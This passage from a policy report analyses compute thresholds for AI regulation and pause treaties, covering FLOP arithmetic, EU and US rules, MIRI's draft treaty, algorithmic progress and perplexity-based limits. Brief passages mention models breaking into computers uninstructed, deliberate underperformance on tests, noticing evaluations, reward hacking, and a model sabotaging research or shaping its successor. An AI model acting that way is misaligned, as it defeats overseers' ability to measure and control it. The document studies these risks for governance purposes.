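A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published both numbers for its model Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

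6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure, having also worked from the parameter count and the size of the dataset.

The formula can greatly overestimate training compute if it counts every parameter of a model that uses only some of them on each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active at a time. With the 14.8 trillion tokens of its main training, the active parameters give about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), reports a close figure of 4 × 10^24 for the finished model. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above a 10^25 threshold. The formula also leaves out the compute a model uses in reinforcement learning to write long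 attempts at a task before it learns from them, which is about two operations per parameter per token.

To turn FLOP into chips and time, one needs to know how hard the chips work. In a large training run, an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips. At 40% of its full 16-bit speed it does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours

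Ten thousand chips would finish in 29 days. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, so the same number of operations would take roughly half the time.

In the same 29 days, a single H100 does 10^21 FLOP, a thousand do 10^24, a hundred thousand do 10^26 and a million do 10^27. Choosing between a legal threshold of 10^24 and one of 10^27 therefore means deciding whether the law should apply to somebody with a thousand chips or only to somebody with a million.

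According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each, so 10,000 would cost a little over $310 million. If the owner spread that price over four years of constant use, a run of 10^25 FLOP would account for about $6 million of it, not counting electricity, buildings, networking, staff and failed experiments. In one of the few public statements about cost, Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI puts that model's compute, very approximately, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, for which the same calculation gives a chip cost of about $22 million, which is consistent with Amodei's statement.

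### Where the line at 10^25 came from

The best-known compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act, dates from late 2023, when negotiators were finishing the law and wanted to single out the most advanced models of the time. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced that December. The threshold is a round number just below both, and no experiment had shown that models become dangerous at that level.

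The Centre for Future Generations' 2024 *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* set the threshold at 10^25 to mark the "unknown frontier", the region where nobody yet knew what models could do or how safe they were. It recommends that governments raise the threshold if models above it turn out to be safe, but also that they lower it as algorithms and hardware improve. Which recommendation should take priority when they conflict depends on whether the threshold is meant to follow the newest models or a fixed level of ability.

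Article 51 of the EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, so regulators and developers don't have to argue over the obvious cases. The European Commission can also decide on its own to put a model of any size in this class if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. The developer of a model in this class has extra duties, but does not need permission to train it or a model ten times larger.

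The threshold once covered only a handful of models, but Epoch AI has now identified 33 above it and another 22 that it believes are below it but cannot rule out. The newest models it names are from mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter at the news service MLex, wrote in April that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above it by the end of 2028.

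Companies and some governments want the EU to raise its compute threshold. In July 2025, MLex reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold on its own, through a delegated act. When it proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus that November, the technology lobby group CCIA complained to Euronews (2025) that the Commission had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold". By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to an update.

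The Omnibus became law in July 2026. It postponed many duties for other kinds of AI system but kept the original timetable for the largest general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The threshold was set to cover the best models of 2023, so it was almost three years out of date by the time the Commission could impose fines.

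### The American line at 10^26

Most American rules set the threshold ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would initially have covered models above the same threshold. The federal AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 also used it to define the models subject to export controls. The Trump administration dropped both the order and the framework in 2025, but 10^26 is still the threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. That law took effect in January 2026, as Tam notes in *United States*.

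In late 2023 the European threshold was just below GPT-4's training compute, so it applied to models that people were already using. The American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, was almost five times GPT-4's compute and above every known model, so it applied only to the next generation. That difference has since disappeared. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

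Anthropic's draft federal bill, which circulated in Congress in October 2026, uses the lower threshold and treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, immediately objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of what the leading models take, roughly 10^27, and that the costs would fall on smaller developers, which would help the richest labs (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

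Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer describes the frontier, but whether small companies would suffer depends on the rest of the bill. The bill builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue is above $500 million or whose annual AI research budget is above $1 billion. Under those tests, a start-up could cross 10^25 without facing any obligations until its revenue or research budget passed one of those limits. This is a sensible way to spare start-ups paperwork, but it would work poorly in a pause, because a model from a company with low revenue can be just as dangerous.

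### One number, several meanings

The proposals for a pause or a treaty use the same few numbers for very different purposes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce an AI treaty, compares the thresholds in several of these proposals, including the plans from MIRI and from Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The table adds the Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 cap and the laws and bills above.

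| Law or proposal | Duty short of a ban | Prohibition threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25: presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | None |
| US executive order of 2023, no longer in force | Above 10^26: report to the government | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Above 10^25: frontier model, with safety duties | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10^25: licence | 10^27 |
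| Aguirre | Above 10^25: licence | 10^27 |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | Licence for any frontier model the cap allows | About 2.2 × 10^25, falling over time |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None specified | 10^25 |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Above 10^22: approval and monitoring | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP means very little unless the rule also specifies what happens above it. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a little more than Llama 3.1-405B took, would have extra duties under the AI Act, need a licence under the plans of Miotti and Aguirre, and break the law under the other three plans. Under the American order, it would not have had to report the run.

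Even supporters of a pause are sometimes unclear about whether a threshold bans larger training runs or only requires notice of them. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as a strict limit in the plan of Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Koopmanschap worked on both papers. But the plan gives 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling that would "trigger higher scrutiny" if crossed, which sounds more like a notice requirement than a ban. The rest of the plan is about hardware that stops a training run at the limit, so a ban is the more natural reading, but a legislator who copied the number would have to decide which of the two to enact.

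The Observatory's cap would let a company repeat GPT-4's training run with newer methods, while a ban at 10^25 would stop that run about halfway through, even though the two limits look almost identical on a logarithmic chart.

Scholefield and Barten also work at the Observatory, but the treaty they recommended with Martin in 2025 is much less strict than the Observatory's 2023 cap. It leaves the choice of threshold to government AI safety institutes. Models above the threshold would be audited, and a state would have to pause a model's development only if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues also found that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do. Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10^21 in an earlier paper, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10^25. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty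 would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25.

Some plans limit computing speed as well as total training compute. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 operations a second and prohibit anything above 10^19, which are the speeds of about 100 and 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten list these next to limits from Aguirre that are ten times higher. If Miotti's upper limit applies to the computers that train a model, it restricts training far more than the ban at 10^27 FLOP, so a plan that looks permissive in the table may be fairly strict in practice. A cluster at that limit, at 40% use, would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. In 100 days it would do about 3.5 × 10^25, slightly less than it took to train Llama 3.1-405B.

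### Too low or too high

A compute threshold can prohibit harmless work if it is too low or miss dangerous models if it is too high. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so any threshold risks one of these mistakes, and anyone proposing a number has to judge which mistake is worse.

Scher and colleagues think that missing a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a harmless one, because they fear extinction and because the mistake is hard to reverse. A government that sets the threshold too low can raise it next year, but if it sets the threshold too high and somebody trains a model that can cause a catastrophe, limits on training no longer help. The government then has to control how people use the model, which is far more invasive. They chose 10^24 FLOP partly because several models close to the frontier in 2025 were only slightly above it, including DeepSeek-R1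 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24.

The compute threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty would prohibit a lot of work that looks harmless. The middle-sized model in Meta's Llama 3 family took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Alibaba's Qwen-2 took 3 × 10^24, according to Epoch AI. Anyone can download both, and people have done so for years without a catastrophe. They could go on using these models under the treaty, but nobody could train another with as much compute. Meta's video generator Movie Gen, at slightly under 10^25 FLOP, would also exceed the threshold. MIRI would make exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars, but somebody would then have to judge which training runs are narrow, and counting FLOP was attractive partly because it avoided that kind of judgement.

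The best reply to this complaint is that methods improve, so a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be much more capable than an old one. Llama 3's safety record is therefore weak evidence of how safe a model made with the same compute in 2028 would be. The reply is correct, but it also means that any fixed threshold will soon be too high to be a cautious limit.

MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, addresses another gap. A ban that counted only models trained from scratch would let a company take an existing model, perhaps one trained with 10^26 FLOP, and keep making it more capable. A separate, lower limit stops this and would still leave plenty of room for small experiments. The automated alignment research described earlier used at most 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP for each training run, less than a five-thousandth of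 even MIRI's monitoring threshold.

The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is low enough to cover university laboratories. MIRI would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At 40% use, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. The hardware limit therefore makes the ban very difficult to break in a small unmonitored room, but a research group could still cross the monitoring threshold there and would have to apply for approval first. The 10^21 threshold that Miotti and Wasil suggested would cover a person who ran one H100 for a month.

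A low threshold is also harder to enforce. A thousand H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that existing methods find most undisclosed facilities only if they have at least about 10,000 H100s and nobody is trying to hide them. A state that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP may therefore be unable to detect some of the runs it forbids. That threshold might still be right, because most companies obey laws even when they could get away with breaking them, but rival governments would be harder to reassure.

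High thresholds avoid these problems, but they can leave too much development unrestricted. When Miotti and Aguirre chose 10^27, it was above every known model, but if Sacks's figure is correct, the leading models have now reached it. A ban at 10^27 would stop companies from making their training runs any larger, while better methods continued to make the models more capable. Most of the protection would come from the conditions the licensing authority set for licences above 10^25. Current models have already broken into other companies' computers without being instructed to, so 10^27 looks like the highest prohibition threshold that could still reasonably be called a pause, and it will soon be too high to count as one.

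Having separate thresholds for reporting and prohibition makes the choice easier, because wrongly catching a harmless model means only that the developer fills in a form in the first case, but loses a product in the second. A government can therefore set the reporting threshold low without doing much damage and debate the ban separately. MIRI, Miotti and Aguirre all set the prohibition threshold a hundred times higher than the reporting threshold, although their reporting thresholds span a factor of a thousand.

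### A first filter or the final word

Most defenders of compute thresholds see them as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued for this in 2024, after Newsom had asked whether rules should depend on a model's size or its actual risks. Under its proposal, regulators would use compute to decide which models to test for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and then restrict only the models found to have them. Without a compute threshold, every new model would need expensive tests that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot, and thousands of those tests would be on models that nobody expects to be dangerous.

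Transformer also considers choosing which models to test by their number of users, the harm they have already done, or how much money their developers spent. The first two are known only after release, and all three track ability less well than compute does. Scholefield and colleagues discuss more technical measures. Parameters are easy to count, but their number rises and falls with training compute and is harder to monitor. There is no agreed measure of data quality, and no way to quantify a model's architecture. PauseAI includes expected capabilities in its threshold but concedes that they are hard to predict.

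This is a persuasive argument for using compute as a filter, but it does not support a ban. Transformer explicitly rejects using compute alone to decide whether a company may release a model, because many large models may be harmless. During a pause, no further test follows the compute check. A run above the prohibition threshold is illegal even if the resulting model would have passed every test, so the law will wrongly prohibit or permit a run whenever compute is a poor measure of its risk.

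People who want a ban anyway have to argue that the second step, testing, doesn't work, and they have some good evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may or may not be able to help anyone build a weapon. If tests can't establish that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, a crude limit on compute may be the best rule available. It would be a temporary emergency rule, because the case for relying on compute alone gets weaker as tests improve.

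The most common objection to compute thresholds is that compute is only loosely linked to danger. Scaling laws are patterns in past results and could stop holding. They also describe averages, and individual models can be far from the average. xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is some 13 times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in the same month and scored in a similar range on public benchmarks. The estimate for Claude is rough, and the true ratio could be as low as five. Even so, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have separated two models that were about equally capable.

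Compute thresholds also apply regardless of what a model is for. Epoch thinks the video generators Sora and Veo 2 are probably above 10^25, although a video generator is unlikely to take over the internet. It searched for biology models of that size and found none. A specialised model for designing proteins or viruses might worry a government more than any video generator, but every threshold in the table except MIRI's would probably miss it. This is a good reason to have separate rules for biological models, but a weaker reason to give up compute thresholds for general-purpose models, where size has been more informative.

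Critics have also pointed to models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve by reasoning at length before they answer. Some of their ability comes from reinforcement learning and from the computing done while people use them, which a count of pretraining compute alone would miss. Transformer suggests adding this compute to the total, or extending the rules to any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, though it admits the second option is "a bit of a fudge". A more serious problem with using the second option for a ban is that developers could not tell beforehand whether a training run was legal, because nobody knows how a model performs until it exists.

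Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, sets duties according to what a system can do. Capability is closer to what legislators care about than a count of operations. Basing duties on it suits a law about safety plans and incident reports, because a company can still write those after it learns what its system can do. A halt needs a rule that a company can apply before it starts training.

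A company could also train a model in secret, perhaps by spreading the work over many sites. Transformer considered this very unlikely, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it. This argument works for a threshold at the frontier but gets weaker as the threshold falls. By the calculation above, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses up only about $600,000 worth of chips, so many more organisations could afford to take that risk.

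Finally, compute is easy to measure only with the developer's records, so an outsider checking whether a company has kept to a limit has to get the number from the company. Epoch AI has a method for estimating training compute from test scores. When it tried the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the European threshold of 10^25. Epoch does not attempt the calculation for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, and can only infer from OpenAI's resources and the models' abilities that they are probably above 10^25.

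## Keeping the threshold accurate as methods improve

A compute threshold limits how much computation can be used to train a model, but researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of FLOP. They filter training data better and improve how a model's parameters are arranged and adjusted. Because of this algorithmic progress, a ban fixed at one number becomes more permissive every year.

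### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If so, three years after its proposed ban took effect, a run just under the limit could produce a model that would originally have needed

10^24 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

A government could compensate by cutting the ban threshold to a third of its level every year, to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. After about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3) it would reach 10^22, where MIRI's approval requirement begins. A single H100 running at 40% of full speed could then exceed the ban threshold in under ten months. To keep the approval threshold a hundred times lower than the ban threshold, the government would have to lower it to 10^20, which the same chip reaches in three days. MIRI wants a halt that might last for decades, and a compute threshold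 alone could not sustain a halt for that long.

The threefold estimate may also be too low. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined models' scores on many tests with data on their training compute, and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls around sixfold a year. The Existential Risk Observatory designed its 2023 cap to fall as methods improve. Starting in November 2023 at 2.2 × 10^25, the size of GPT-4's training run, the cap would now be about 8 × 10^23 at the threefold rate and 10^23 at the sixfold rate, both stricter than MIRI's ban.

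An experiment on small models suggests the opposite. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

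| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Time until a falling ban reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | About 1.9-fold | 6.7 × 10^24 | 7.3 years |
| MIRI | 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI | 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 years |

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Many improvements do little for a small training run and a lot for a big one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which using only some of a model's parameters on each token might make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times more efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times more efficient. If real improvements behave like this, a ban with a low threshold loosens more slowly than one with a high threshold, because the permitted runs are too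 small to get the full benefit. That is a point in favour of MIRI's low threshold, although nobody has measured how large the effect is at 10^24 FLOP.

### The acceleration of 2026

All three estimates are based largely on models from before 2026, and progress has since sped up. In November, OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster.

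This does not mean that methods are improving seven times faster, since a bigger training run also lowers loss. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that the whole jump may come from a backlog of research. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, so the fast fall in loss should end when the backlog does. Whether the cause was a new trend or a single jump, a government's fixed threshold would have been badly out of date within months.

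The evidence from Anthropic is more directly about methods. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause, so a compute threshold could not detect this kind of progress. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

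On 4 December Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. David Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 for the leading models is therefore at least ten times too high for most of Anthropic's. These models would fall below both a ban at 10^27 and the American reporting line at 10^26.

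### Ability that pretraining compute does not explain

Developers have also found ways to make a model more capable after pretraining. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length before answering. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-4.5 but took less pretraining compute, partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

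MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would stop the largest efforts of this kind but still allow a lot of training. Generating attempts at a task and learning from them takes about eight operations per parameter per token, so a model with 37 billion active parameters could get through about 340 billion tokens of reinforcement learning before reaching the limit, or about 34 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

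A limit on training compute does not cover the computation a model uses to answer questions. The same model could make a thousand attempts at a hard problem, each 10,000 tokens long, for about 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or half an hour on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. If somebody can check which attempt is right, this may solve problems that the model usually fails. During a pause, companies would still have all their chips and could use far more computation on each answer than they do now. They would also be free to write better software for using existing models as agents.

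A smaller model can also be trained on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation. Its training run may be well under the threshold, because the FLOP used to train the larger model do not count towards the smaller model's total. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow so closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, because Chinese labs also copy efficiency gains that American labs have already proven and buy the same specialised training tasks more cheaply.

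A pause that left existing models in use would let anyone keep distilling from the best of them. But it would stop better ones from appearing, so distillation would mostly help developers below the frontier catch up. A legislator could add the teacher model's compute to the student's total, but then almost any small model trained on text from Claude or GPT-6 would break the law, including harmless ones. Developers could also break the rule without knowing it, because a lot of text on the internet now comes from such models.

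### Revising the number

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would let its parties change the thresholds at any time. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions under an executive council that initially has two members, the United States and China. They keep the council small partly so that it can change the agreement quickly.

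A fixed schedule would spare the council an annual argument and let companies plan, but its errors compound. If the law lowers the ban threshold threefold a year while the compute needed for the same capability falls sixfold, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years. If the rates are reversed, it will be eight times too low and will forbid training runs that nobody meant it to cover.

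The threshold does not have to fall quickly to keep up with ordinary progress. In 30 days, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 9% at the threefold rate and 14% at the sixfold rate. But if somebody suddenly found a way to train with a tenth of the compute, a lab with a thousand H100s could start and finish a run of 10^24 FLOP within those 30 days. An emergency reduction in the threshold would therefore have to take effect at once, with political approval afterwards.

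The technical body also has to know how fast methods are improving. It could repeat Patel and Han's experiment cheaply, since a run of 10^19 FLOP takes one H100 about seven hours, but that would only cover published methods. Companies keep their best methods secret, and a falling threshold would give them another reason to, because every gain they revealed would lower their own limit. The body would therefore need inspectors with access to the companies' unpublished methods.

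### Restricting research

The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They describe these restrictions as narrow but expect that the scope may grow. Verification would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, because researchers can develop new ideas without a large stock of chips.

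Such a ban is difficult to keep narrow while still making it work. Hobbyists compete in public to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, half the number that MIRI would allow outside monitored facilities. Developers have since used one of their contributions, a method for adjusting parameters called Muon, to train frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2. A limit on hardware would not have prevented this. If Patel and Han are right that better data contributed more than better models, a ban on new model designs would also miss the larger source of progress. Extending the ban to data would affect people who collect, clean and filter text, many of whom have no interest in superintelligence.

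Researchers would need permission to publish methods for training language models efficiently. This would harm science considerably, because the same methods can also help chemists and hospitals. It would also harm alignment researchers, who use many of the same techniques. The requirement would be easier to justify for a pause of a few years than for one of several decades, but algorithmic progress matters most in a long pause.

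Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capabilities research for a rule weaker than a pause, which would limit how much compute companies use to improve AI. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their work, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They ignore activities that use little compute, which is reasonable for slowing companies down. In a long pause, though, ideas that take little compute to develop, like Muon, are the ones that let developers train more capable models without crossing the threshold.

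A government could also avoid having to set and revise a threshold for training runs by forbidding frontier companies to train at all. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make them spend all their compute on serving customers. People could still make models more efficient to run, and companies could stockpile AI-written training data for later. The group sees this as a stopgap, and it would also halt alignment research that needs the companies' chips.

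### Perplexity

Jakub Pachocki proposed a different yardstick in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Log-perplexity, which is the same thing as loss, is the average of the negative logarithms:

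−(ln 1/2 + ln 1/8) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.39

Perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, so the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options. If a better model gave both tokens a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2 and its log-perplexity 0.69.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would have taken more than three years at the pace before 2026, but takes about five months at the pace since.

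He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and to stop at each one until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he has set no first limit and no date.

The main advantage of a loss threshold over a FLOP threshold is that progress in pretraining does not loosen it, because loss falls whether a company uses more compute, better data or a better algorithm. Developers can also forecast loss before a run and measure it during the run, so they could stop at the limit.

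Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures he used, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
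|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reasoning, and the table suggests how large those gains can be.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies can move the number by changing how they arrange training or format the test. Companies currently want low loss, but under a limit they would want their models to look worse than they are. A company could leave code out of pretraining and teach it afterwards, for example. The published figures also can't be compared directly, since each lab tests on its own code. Even OpenAI's own models do not all divide text into tokens the same way, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of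 Intelligence*, raises the concern that the graph may not correct for this. An outside body would have to keep a secret test text, score every lab's base models on it, and measure loss per character so that the choice of tokens did not matter.

Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Results from Anthropic's recent models give this some support. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that the company's automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan adds that larger models are also better at noticing tests, so some of the improvement may not be real.

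These objections are reasons not to use perplexity as the only limit, but a technical body could still use it to revise a limit on FLOP. When a pause begins, the body would record the loss that the best run of 10^24 FLOP achieves. Each year, it would determine the least compute needed to reach the same loss with current methods, and that amount would become the new limit. Post-training would need a separate limit.

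### Measuring abilities directly

Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability indices, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. An index such as Epoch's puts models and benchmarks on one scale. A model does well on benchmarks below its level and badly on those above it, so models that took different tests can be compared by accounting for how hard each test was. Unlike loss, the index rises when reinforcement learning makes a model more capable.

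A threshold based on benchmark scores would suffer from a shortage of hard tests. When a model solves nearly everything, its score depends heavily on the few benchmarks that remain. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's estimate of the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete ranged from 5 to 66 hours. A legal limit anywhere in that range would be impossible to apply fairly. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks also overstate what models do in messy real work. If so, a limit would take effect too early.

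A company under a capability limit could train its model to deliberately do badly on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having AI systems search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. Auditors would also need private benchmarks and access to unreleased models. But the score is available only after training, so an index is better suited to deciding what a company may do next with a model than whether it may train one.

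### Older models for research, and a cap on risk

If AI is now responsible for much of the progress in methods, a government could restrict the AI that does the research. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this research. Amodei's proposal, which Tech Trenches also describes, is the same idea with a much shorter wait of 60 to 90 days. The public would get new models before the labs could use them to build successors, and the wait would delay any attempt by a model to sabotage research or shape its successor. The rule would have little downside if AI turned out not to speed up research much.

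A training date is easy to check, but companies could keep updating an old model and claim it was still old, or describe research as product development. Auditors would have to see what models were doing inside the company and decide which of that work was AI research. Exceptions for safety work would be useful but easy to abuse, and the group would drop them if they made the rule too complicated.

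Its most ambitious proposal is to limit risk itself. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and might require each company to stay below 1% a month. Unlike a limit on FLOP or loss, this would let a company move faster if it used safer methods.

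A limit of 1% is less strict than it sounds. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month for a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 30%. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project admits that its 1% limit is enormously high and that even this might be hard to achieve.

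Companies would press assessors to report low risk, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Nobody could easily prove an assessor wrong, because the only decisive evidence would be a catastrophe. METR had unusual access to Anthropic and still doubted that the company's methods would detect a rise in risk, so assessors today are far from able to distinguish a risk of 0.5% a month from 1%. A compute threshold is a much cruder guide to danger, but an inspector can check whether a company has exceeded it.

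## Registering labs and reporting training runs

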